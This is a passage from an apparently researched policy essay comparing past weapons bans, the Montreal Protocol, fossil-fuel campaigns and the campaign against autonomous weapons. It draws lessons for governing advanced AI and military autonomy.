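Air warfare shows how these beliefs can shift. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons were too inaccurate to be very useful, and the delegates set a time limit because they expected better airships soon. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban, but it now wanted another because aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. Too few states agreed. An Italian pilot bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. In the early 1930s the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but governments rejected the plan, partly because civil aircraft could also drop bombs.

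According to the article, this was not a complete failure. Governments felt obliged to justify bombing cities, and the League of Nations invoked unratified rules from 1923 when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China. But states did not agree on formal rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, long after bombers had destroyed much of Hamburg and Tokyo. An early rule may have helped the drafters of the later one, but it did very little to protect residents of those cities.

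Bullets are better evidence that early rules can be extended to later weapons. In the 1890s Britain began making the "dum-dum", a bullet that expanded in the body without exploding. The British government insisted that the St Petersburg Declaration did not cover it, but found it harder to explain how the bullet fit the Declaration's spirit. Delegates at The Hague banned expanding bullets in 1899, partly because they resembled explosive ones and partly because other powers thought the ban would mainly hurt Britain. Britain accepted the ban in 1907. Almost a century later, campaigners against blinding lasers relied on the St Petersburg Declaration's principle of unnecessary suffering.

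Even so, the general claim is hard to test. Nearly every rule in the laws of war has some precedent, so a researcher who looks for the influence of an earlier rule will usually find it. The article also does not compare its three cases with weapons that states regulated only after long use, such as landmines.

### When the value is high or unknown

States accepted lasting bans on explosive bullets and blinding lasers because these weapons were easy to define, caused gruesome injuries and did little that other weapons could not do. Morton Royse, who wrote on the law of bombing in 1928, argued that the more effective a weapon is, the less states tend to restrict it. A government deciding early doesn't know how effective a weapon will be. One way around this problem is a temporary ban, like the balloon ban. Temporary bans are easy to accept, but they expire just as the weapon becomes valuable,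 when a ban would matter most.

Delegates can also agree to a permanent ban because they underrate a weapon. The 1899 conference banned shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American delegate, objected that nobody could call such shells cruel before anyone had developed them. According to Price, other states found the ban easy to accept because they assumed gas was not essential in war. From 1915 both sides used it on a huge scale. The ban did not protect the soldiers in the trenches, but Price maintains that it survived and later grew stronger, partly because it already existed in law.

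Advanced AI fits the conditions for an early ban poorly. The Hoover Institution lists four obstacles to regulating military AI under international law: unclear definitions, civilian uses, rivalry between states and the difficulty of checking compliance. These obstacles were much smaller for delegates in 1868, who could define the weapon by its weight and contents. AI developers and governments also expect very large gains from the technology, so limits on general capability would require them to give up something they consider valuable. A preventive ban is more likely to succeed if it covers a single use that they could do without, especially if the harm resembles one that people already fear. States that expect to fall behind may support wider limits, as Britain did with aircraft in 1907, but the leading states have little reason to join them.

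### Restraint, or lack of demand?

No army is known to have fielded purpose-built blinding lasers on any scale since 1995. This could mean that the norm works or that armies never much wanted the weapon.

The strongest evidence for the norm is the cancelled American laser. The Army described it as a weapon against optical equipment, and Human Rights Watch thought Perry had worded his policy to protect it. The protocol would probably have allowed the laser too, but the Pentagon gave it up. After the protocol's adoption, an Army lawyer wrote that it prohibited only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers, and Perry rejected that reading in 1996. According to the Acronym Institute, the ICRC also believed rifle-sized blinding lasers had been close to large-scale production, so the ban was aimed at a weapon that was likely to be made.

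But demand was weak. Peters cites military studies that called these lasers "highly effective force multipliers", but estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding a single system. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the programmes and concluded that the lasers would add little on a battlefield full of guided weapons. The Marine Corps also worried that its troops would be easy targets for enemy lasers when using binoculars. The Pentagon therefore gave up a weapon it had struggled to make useful and gained a rule against its enemies using it. The norm probably explains why the programme ended when it did, but low demand better explains why no government has tried hard to revive it.

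The history of the explosive bullet since 1868 also suggests that demand matters. The *International Affairs* article describes this ban as mostly unchallenged, which is true of bullets meant to explode inside a person but not of the 400-gram limit. Trobec (2026), writing for an organisation of European army commanders, notes that explosive munitions such as 20-millimetre cannon shells and 40-millimetre grenades are now common, although they appear to breach the Declaration. In 2010 the US Army began field-testing a gun that fires small airburst rounds at people, and Ruys asked whether the customary ban covered it.

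*Exploding Bullets (Rule 78)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) describes a narrower rule in customary law, which prohibits shooting people with bullets that explode in the body. The United States interprets the rule even more narrowly. According to the law site Just Security, American military lawyers object only to bullets designed to explode in the body, while the ICRC also objects to those that do so in practice. The ban has held for the use that armies needed least, but governments have largely set aside its weight limit when they wanted a weapon.

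## Ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels: how costs and treaty design decide adoption

Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because they had little use for them, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were harder to give up. By the 1970s manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. But CFCs destroy ozone, a gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs. They had phased out these chemicals worldwide by 2010, and every UN member has joined the treaty.

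A country that clears its landmines protects its own farmers whatever other countries do. CFCs, however, do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever they escape, according to an OECD report on the treaty. A country that stops using them therefore bears the full cost, while every country shares the benefit, including those that do nothing. Economists call such a benefit a global public good, and they call enjoying it without paying free riding.

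### From a hypothesis to the ozone hole

CFCs were popular because they were cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable and very stable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that this stability lets CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine catalyzes the breakdown of ozone, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

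Americans reacted first. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer goods company, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and Oregon banned them from spray cans. In 1978 the federal government banned non-essential CFC aerosols. DuPont, the American chemical company that led the world in CFC production, had opposed such limits. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont joined other firms in paying for research and warned that more than 200,000 American jobs depended on the industry. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

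European governments rejected the American ban on CFCs in aerosols, and their producers went on selling them. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban. The ban also left them with too much factory capacity, so they could not raise their prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont's CFC business was no longer very profitable, and the company had learned that domestic rules could hurt it while sparing its foreign rivals.

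Pressure for further limits then faded. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules beyond aerosols, and producers and users formed a lobby group to oppose the proposal. Reports by the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to add new regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

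In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on the ozone problem but set no limits on CFCs. That year British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Data from American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the loss because programmers had set their computers to reject readings so far below the models' predictions. Scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it. But newspapers could describe a "hole" more vividly than a gradual decline, and Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one".

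### Why DuPont changed sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence in light of industry-wide figures that showed CFC production growing, and found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the head of the industry's lobby group concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. That September, after the lobby group announced that it had changed its position, DuPont publicly supported international limits.

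Maxwell and Briscoe argue that commercial interest lay behind this decision. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. The substitutes needed complex engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep out smaller competitors. Refrigerator makers would not object much to the price because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. An international limit would also bind European firms, unlike the American aerosol ban.

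Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont had identified possible substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and in 1986 the industry still thought it needed about five years to develop them. DuPont's advantage was that it could expect to win the market for substitutes once a treaty created one. A proposal may therefore not need a finished substitute if a strong firm expects to profit from making it. The Option Space, a newsletter that studies past disasters for lessons about AI, gives a different account, suggesting that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives when the ozone hole appeared.

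European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and accepted only limits that allowed some growth. The European Community, then twelve countries, led the opposition to controls. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that during the talks his side came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. He also remembers an Indian diplomat telling him that ozone was a "rich man's problem" that needed a "rich man's solution".

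### What the Montreal Protocol required

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) prints the original text, which covered five CFCs and three halons, chemicals used mainly in fire extinguishers. Members had to freeze their production and consumption of the CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut both by 20 per cent from July 1993 and by half from July 1998. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze, from 1992. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its limit by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead.

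*Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) presents evidence that producers strategically raised output before the negotiations, because a higher 1986 baseline would make later cuts easier. World production rose as a result. When people expect a treaty to set limits as a percentage of past activity, they have a reason to do more of it first.

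The Montreal Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986, had ratified it. Small countries could not bring it into force without the large users. The United States ratified in April 1988, and Britain and the European Community followed on 16 December.

Once the treaty was in force, members had a year to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members. They were later to ban imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and consider a ban on products made with them. From 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when they calculated their own consumption, so these sales would use up part of their allowance. A non-member could be exempted from the import bans if the members found that it was fully complying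 with the limits, so the bans were aimed at countries that kept using CFCs rather than at all non-members.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years. In 1990 members meeting in London also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer members' compliance costs. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Both might have become large CFC producers, and neither had much reason to accept the original terms.

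The most unusual provision let members tighten the limits without a new treaty. Expert panels would review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, and members could then adjust the cuts for chemicals already on the list. If they tried and failed to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided they accounted for at least half of members' total consumption of those chemicals. The decision bound every member, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

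Adding new chemicals was slower. The United Nations handbook on the Protocol explains that the 1992 adjustments bound all parties, while the 1990 amendment bound only the states that ratified it.

Members used both procedures often. In London they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they set the end of 1995 as the deadline for developed countries. The list has grown from eight chemicals to more than ninety. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, members agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many uses and warm the climate but do not harm ozone. Governments that signed in 1987 could not have known how much they would eventually have to give up, and they might well have refused if the first text had contained the final rules. The adjustment procedure worked partly because substitutes became available as the limits fell.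 Anyone who wants to lower a limit over time, including a cap on AI training, would have to consider whether the same would happen.

### Why joining paid

The economist Scott Barrett thinks the treaty's design explains much of its success. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he writes that a treaty of this kind must attract broad participation, make members comply, and do both while requiring large changes in behaviour. A treaty can easily manage one or two of these. For example, almost every country joined the 1992 climate convention and complied with it perfectly, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

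His main contrast is with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could cancel out the penalty by negotiating a looser limit for that period. Russia joined with a limit well above its actual emissions. The treaty relied on members to carry out their own penalties, and it put no pressure on countries outside it.

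The following example, with invented numbers, shows how trade restrictions can change this. Suppose that ten states can each cut emissions at a cost of 5, and that each cut gives every state, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 5, a net gain of 5. But a state that cuts alone gains 1 and pays 5, a net loss of 4. Cutting leaves a state 4 worse off however many others cut, because it benefits from their cuts either way. If each state considers only its own payoff, none will cut.

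Now suppose the states that cut form a treaty, and each member's trade restrictions cause an outsider a loss of 1. An outsider still benefits from the members' cuts but loses as much from their restrictions.

| Other states in the treaty | Joining | Staying out, no trade restrictions | Staying out, with trade restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
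| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

Without restrictions, a state is always better off by 4 if it stays out. With them, joining is better once at least five other states have joined. Two outcomes are then stable, because no state wants to be the first to join and none wants to leave once all have joined. Every state would rather have all join than none, but they may all stay out because each is waiting for the others.

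A minimum-participation clause helps states reach the better outcome. If the treaty takes effect only when six states have ratified it, a state that ratifies early has no obligations until five others do the same. Once they do, membership is worth 1 to it and staying out is worth 0, so ratifying never leaves it worse off than waiting. The Montreal Protocol had such a clause, which required ratification by eleven states representing two-thirds of consumption.

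In the same example, if outsiders retaliate and each of them costs every member 1, a state gains from joining only when at least seven others are in. With two or three more powerful holdouts, the treaty might never reach that point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, similarly find, using a formal model, that linking trade to a public good is less likely to help when outsiders can retaliate, and that countries may fail to reach universal membership even when it is stable.

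They also tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. In one version, a single vote was enough to link trade to the public good. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point. Players attempted the link more often in the first version, but they coordinated more successfully in the second, and groups ended up better off overall. The players did not have legislatures or export industries, so the experiment is better evidence about how such clauses work in principle than about how governments behave.

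In *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, Wagner (2016) used ratification dates to estimate whether one state's decision to join the Montreal Protocol made others join sooner or later. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early ratifications encouraged others because of the trade restrictions. The estimate depends on his model, since states may also ratify at about the same time in response to the same news. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the restrictions. That is consistent with an effective threat, but it makes the threat's effect hard to separate from that of the Multilateral Fund, which came a few years later.

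Barrett accepts that the Montreal Protocol began under unusually good conditions. Ozone loss harmed every country, whereas gradual climate change will have some winners. Substitutes cost little compared with the skin cancer deaths they prevented, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements. CFCs were also easy to recognise at a border, but a climate treaty that used trade restrictions to stop industries from moving abroad would require knowing how much carbon was emitted in making each product. Even in Montreal, members abandoned a proposed ban on goods made with CFCs because experts judged it impractical. Barrett's design can make joining worthwhile only if the trade restrictions harm outsiders more than making the cuts would.

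### Fossil fuels: solving a problem governments already have

Campaigners against fossil fuels have rarely been able to use trade restrictions. *What Drives Norm Success* (Blondeel, Colgan and Van de Graaf, 2019) explains why some of their campaigns have done better than others by problem linkage, which means tying a proposal to a problem that adopters already want solved, even if campaigners care about a different one. Unlike bargaining, in which a government concedes on one issue to gain on another, problem linkage uses the same measure for both purposes.

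Blondeel and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Actors with nothing in common may support the same rule, as Baptists and bootleggers both supported Prohibition in the United States. Or a single actor may have two goals, neither of which is enough to persuade it alone. For example, an investor might sell coal shares because they are both harmful and risky. Blondeel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their evidence how much each of these contributes.

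The researchers studied two campaigns, one to end government subsidies for fossil fuels and one to persuade investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. They followed each over time and recorded separately whether institutions endorsed the norm and whether governments or investors changed their behavior. They chose cases that seemed suited to their theory, to see whether it was plausible enough to test further.

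In the 1980s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund urged governments to cut fuel subsidies because the subsidies were expensive and distorted the economy. Some borrowing countries did so as a condition of their loans, but few others followed. A 1992 World Bank study linked the subsidies to climate change. The environment ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed subsidies in 1994, but the G7 leaders left them out of their summit statement. Blondeel and colleagues suggest that the G7 governments did not then have an urgent budget problem that subsidy reform could solve.

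At their 2009 summit in Pittsburgh, the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, promised to phase out fossil fuel subsidies. The financial crisis had left many governments looking for savings, and the Obama administration wanted to bring climate policy into the G20's economic agenda. Over thirty states now support reform as a group, and more than forty countries had begun reforms by the time of the study. The International Energy Agency estimated that consumer subsidies were $493 billion in 2014 and would have been $610 billion without the reforms made since 2009. The campaign's leading organisation changed its arguments from country to country, and most of its programmes emphasised domestic concerns such as public spending or access to energy.

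The other campaign, for divestment, began in 2011 when students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania made a moral argument for it. Some churches and foundations agreed, but Harvard and Brown resisted, and Stanford gave up only coal. Large investors' attitudes shifted after Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned in 2015 that climate policy could make some of their assets lose their value. In 2019 Norway decided to sell its sovereign wealth fund's shares in about 150 oil and gas companies, saying this would reduce the country's exposure to oil prices.

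By May 2019, campaigners had counted 1,056 institutions, with $8.77 trillion in assets, that had promised to divest from fossil fuels. Little of that money had ever been invested in them, and Blondeel and colleagues found no systematic evidence that the campaign had made it more expensive for fossil fuel companies to raise money. Norway's decision covered about 1.2 per cent of its fund's shareholdings. Almost 85 per cent of the promises came from public, religious, educational and charitable bodies rather than ordinary commercial investors. The financial argument widened the coalition but persuaded only a minority of the investors it was aimed at.

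The subsidy case supports problem linkage better, though the theory does not easily explain the 1980s. Many borrowing governments had severe budget problems then, and the argument for reform was entirely about budgets, yet few of them acted without pressure from lenders. Blondeel and colleagues answer that the economic and environmental arguments worked better together than the economic one did alone. But campaigners had been combining the two since the late 1990s, and the G20 leaders made their promise only in 2009, after a financial crisis and a change of American administration, so the comparison cannot show how much the combination itself contributed. Oil prices also fell sharply in late 2014, which let governments remove subsidies without raising pump prices. When energy prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the International Energy Agency's estimate of consumer subsidies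 passed $1 trillion for the first time.

This is a general weakness of problem linkage. A government that adopts a rule to save money may drop it when keeping it becomes expensive, just as some of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty when they felt less safe. The Montreal Protocol was less exposed to such changes because a member that left would have faced trade restrictions, and because firms that had built new factories did not want to return to CFCs.

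### Did science or interest protect the ozone layer?

Participants usually credit the scientists. Benedick calls science the indispensable element, and without Molina and Rowland nobody would have thought to regulate CFCs in time. Haas gives the best-known theoretical version of this view in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He attributes much of the result to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and a belief about what governments should do. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Haas concludes that they affected both when the rules came and how strict they were.

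His case is strongest for the years after 1987. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan, and that CFCs and halons were responsible. That month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and two years later governments agreed on a full phase-out. The treaty's expert panels then supplied the evidence for further cuts.

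The network's membership makes the claim harder to assess. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, lists Rowland, Molina and the British scientist Joseph Farman, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If the network includes the people who ran the American negotiations, its influence on them is unsurprising, and it's less clear whether the scientists persuaded the officials or the officials chose to listen to scientists they agreed with.

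The science was also unsettled when governments signed the treaty. Benedick stresses that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed no sign of increasing, and models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emissions. European and American officials had access to the same reports but drew opposite conclusions about what to do. Scientific persuasion does not explain this difference, or why climate scientists have had so much less success.

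Commercial interests explain the difference well. American producers had already lost the aerosol market and were selling CFCs at low prices, while European producers still had a business to protect. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) adds that governments depended on companies to develop replacements, which gave those companies influence over how fast the treaty could move. Costs to users were also modest. This resembles what Blondeel and colleagues call problem linkage, since limiting CFCs offered DuPont a way out of a weak business, although the treaty's sponsors were not trying to help the company.

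But commercial interests do not explain when DuPont changed its position. The company had earned little from its main CFCs since the late 1970s and had known of possible substitutes for almost as long, yet in 1980 it helped to organise the opposition to new rules and then stopped its research on substitutes. By 1986 the ozone hole had alarmed Americans, the EPA was threatening strict limits, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growth in CFC use was dangerous. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit, but they also name the political effect of the hole and the threat of domestic rules as causes. Science and public alarm seem to have changed what DuPont stood to gain from regulation, and its new position then made a treaty much easier to reach.

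The treaty's members later added methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill soil pests, to the list of ozone-depleting chemicals. They agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2005, and the treaty's trade rules and scientific panels covered it too. But strawberry and tomato growers argued that they had no equally good replacement, and the United States obtained exemptions that let them keep using it for about another decade. Because the science and treaty design were much the same as for CFCs, the cost of switching is the most likely reason that this phase-out went more slowly.

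## Autonomous weapons: a successful campaign launch and thirteen years without a treaty

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person intervening. Simple versions have long existed. Some ships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and the Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source. Campaigners worry more about AI, which could let almost any weapon find and attack people without a soldier's decision. In 2013 they launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the next year governments began discussing the subject in Geneva. In November 2026 those governments again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

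Members of the ozone treaty could tighten its limits because substitutes for CFCs became available. An army has no obvious substitute for a weapon that reacts faster than its operator, or one that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. The lack of a substitute helps explain why no treaty exists, but not why campaigners ignored the issue for years or why it then reached the United Nations within months.

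### Why the leading organisations waited until 2012

By 2004 scholars such as the German physicist Jürgen Altmann were warning about the military use of AI. In 2009 a small group of academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which spent the next few years talking mostly to other experts. The issue drew serious political attention only after Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. The campaign started the following April. By that summer Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had reported on the subject to the Human Rights Council. A few months later, governments made their first statements about it in a General Assembly committee.

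The weapons had changed little in that time, but the group of organisations working on the issue had changed, as Carpenter's work on gatekeepers would predict. Her 2011 article compared landmines and blinding lasers, which had attracted major campaigns, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which had not. Depleted uranium is a dense, toxic metal that armies use in armour-piercing shells, and small groups had campaigned against it for years. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, the two gatekeepers in this field, had backed the bans on landmines and lasers but had not taken up the other two weapons.

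The features of the weapons do not distinguish these cases as clearly. Blinding lasers had hardly any known victims when the ICRC took them up in 1989, and autonomous weapons had few in 2009, when the gatekeepers did not take them up. But by 1989 armies had already used some lasers in battle, so they seemed less futuristic than they had in the 1970s, and everyone knew what blindness was.

Alternatively, gatekeepers may choose issues that are likely to succeed anyway, in which case their support would accompany success without causing it. For instance, doctors disagreed about how much harm depleted uranium did, and that alone might have kept a cautious organisation away. Whether gatekeepers' support causes success matters less for forecasting than for theory, since their decisions would be a useful signal either way, but it matters a great deal to campaigners deciding whether to spend time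 seeking that support.

*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), by Carpenter and her colleagues, reports a series of focus groups with people who work for gatekeepers, the powerful organisations at the centre of a network. The participants worked in human security, a field concerned with the safety of people rather than of states. They discussed why gatekeepers select some issues and pass over others, and they judged specific candidate issues.

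Their answers fell into five sets of factors. The first three were the entrepreneur who brings the issue, such as whether that person is credible; the organisation that might adopt it, including its mandate and resources; and the broader political context. The other two were the attributes of the issue itself and relations within the network, meaning who already works on a problem and how taking it up would affect an organisation's partners. When participants evaluated particular issues, they returned much more consistently to the issue's attributes and relations within the network.

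Carpenter and her colleagues emphasize network relations because these also shape how people see the other factors. A problem may look eccentric while only a few academics discuss it and urgent once a respected partner does, even though the evidence is the same. This makes "issue attributes" hard to use as a predictor, since outsiders and gatekeepers may see an issue's attributes differently.

Focus groups are limited because participants speak in front of other professionals and may be reluctant to say that a donor disliked an issue or that a rival had claimed it first. Still, the findings fit the history of autonomous weapons fairly well. The issue had weak attributes, since it had no victims and was strongly associated with films. The network was also busy, because many of the people who would later run the campaign were working on the cluster munitions ban until 2008. Once that treaty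 was in place, they had time and a working coalition.

Carpenter's account also passed a modest test. She had classed autonomous weapons as a neglected issue before anyone knew that Human Rights Watch would adopt it, and when it did, other organisations followed quickly. By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. But her theory gave no way to predict when Human Rights Watch would change its mind, which a forecaster in 2011 would most have wanted to know.

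The network that helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda also supplied the campaign's methods. Veterans of the campaigns that won bans on landmines and cluster munitions planned the campaign's strategy, briefed diplomats and organised its presence at the UN. But it proved difficult to determine whether an autonomous weapon is a weapon in the same sense as a landmine.

### How the campaign differed from its models

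Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against landmines and blinding lasers. They chose these two because diplomats in Geneva kept citing them as parallels. Both had ended in bans, but governments had agreed the ban on blinding lasers inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the ban on landmines outside it. For each campaign, Rosert and Sauer looked at how it presented the issue, how it mobilised actors and which institution it worked through.

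| | Landmines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Lost limbs, with photographs and hospital records | Permanent blindness, which people could easily imagine | No characteristic injury and few known victims |
| Target of the ban | A recognisable device | A laser designed to blind | A function that engineers can add to many weapons |
| Legal principle | Armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers | Armies must not cause unnecessary suffering | Human control, which no treaty required |
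| Leading states | Canada, Belgium and others | Sweden and France | No champion |
| Forum | A separate process with a two-thirds vote | The convention, by consensus | The convention, by consensus |

The new campaign mobilised support as well as its predecessors had. Human Rights Watch and the UN secretary-general supported its aims, and the ICRC was moving towards a call for new law. Tens of thousands of experts and public figures signed open letters. The Future of Life Institute, an American group outside the campaign but sympathetic to it, helped produce *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched film about swarms of small drones that hunt people. Polls in many countries found growing majorities against autonomous weapons.

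The campaign had more trouble presenting the issue. Its name attracted journalists, who routinely illustrated their stories with the Terminator. The name also helped opponents, who could say that governments were speculating about weapons that did not exist. The same objection had delayed the ban on blinding lasers for years.

Defining the weapons was even harder. Diplomats called them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", though autonomy raises much the same questions when a weapon only injures. They spent some time discussing whether a machine could have free will, then settled on a functional test from an American military directive. A weapon counts as autonomous if it performs the two critical functions, selecting and attacking a target, without human intervention.

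This test, though, identifies a way of operating rather than a type of weapon. A change of settings can let a drone that needed an operator's approval attack by itself. A drone may also navigate on its own but leave the choice of target to a person. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely controlled one. Landmines and laser rifles also came in many designs, but an inspector could identify one by examining it. Campaigners find it difficult to stigmatise a weapon that nobody can identify by its appearance.

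The legal argument was also weaker than it looked. The campaign argued that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, as campaigners had argued about mines. That will always be true of mines, but software might improve enough to make the distinction. If it does, an argument based on indiscriminate harm will no longer apply, and supporters of autonomous weapons may even claim that the machines comply with the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. The principle that these weapons most clearly violate is human control, and no treaty yet contains it.

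### Replacing a ban with a duty of human control

Rosert and Sauer drew three recommendations from their comparison. Campaigners should rest their case on human dignity rather than on harm to civilians. They should ask for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They should also stay inside the convention but challenge its practice of deciding by consensus.

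The dignity argument is that a machine which decides to kill treats a person as an object, however accurate it is. Rosert and Sauer expect the public to respond to this argument more viscerally. Sceptics can reply that being killed by an artillery shell is no more dignified, and that relatives of a dead civilian might prefer an accurate machine to a careless human. The argument also applies mainly to weapons aimed at people. It does not cover systems that destroy missiles or unmanned radar stations, so a rule based on dignity alone would leave much military autonomy untouched, which could make the rule easier to accept.

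A treaty could avoid having to define a category of forbidden weapons by requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever the hardware. Article 36, a British organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate. Rosert and Sauer, who favour the idea, still call the concept "quite fuzzy". If a computer proposes a target every twenty seconds and an officer approves each one with a click, a human has made every decision, but few people would call that control meaningful. Drafters could be more exact by limiting how long a weapon may search, over what area and for which kinds of target, or by requiring that an operator be able to stop it.

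Even a precise duty would be difficult to enforce. Investigators can examine the remains of a mine, but they cannot tell from a crater whether an officer considered the target before approving the strike. To find out, they would need access to the army's software, its logs and probably its operators. For the clarity predictor, this means the recommendation makes the rule easier to draft but does not make breaches easier to detect.

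Campaigners accepted much of this advice, and had begun to move in that direction before Rosert and Sauer published it. The campaigners' 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty already included a positive duty of control. The campaign, now named Stop Killer Robots, calls for "new international law to ensure human control over force". It also campaigns against "digital dehumanisation", which is close to the dignity argument. But it still seeks a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

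There is a good case for keeping some prohibition. If a treaty contains only a general duty, each army decides what adequate control means, and a government can claim to comply without changing anything. A ban on weapons that target people would also be simpler to explain to the public, but opponents would object more strongly to it for the same reason.

Many governments have reached a similar combination of prohibition and regulation. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the 2026 review conference, said the next round of talks should establish which weapons the existing laws of war forbid and which they permit under conditions, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The talks are now stuck mainly on whether to have binding rules at all, rather than on the weapon category that troubled Rosert and Sauer.

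### Thirteen years of consensus

The parties to the convention held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. For years they authorised the group only to discuss the subject and report back. In 2019 they asked it to consider "aspects of the normative and operational framework". Campaigners complained that the process was going slow and aiming low.

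In 2023 the parties gave the group a somewhat firmer task. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, quotes the mandate to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The parties also told the group not to prejudge the nature of that instrument, so it could be a treaty or a non-binding statement. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a "rolling text" of possible provisions and revised it from session to session.

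The number of countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025, when Brazil spoke for them, to more than 70 a year later. On 22 October 2026 a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites the Guardian. France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico backed the proposal, but Britain did not.

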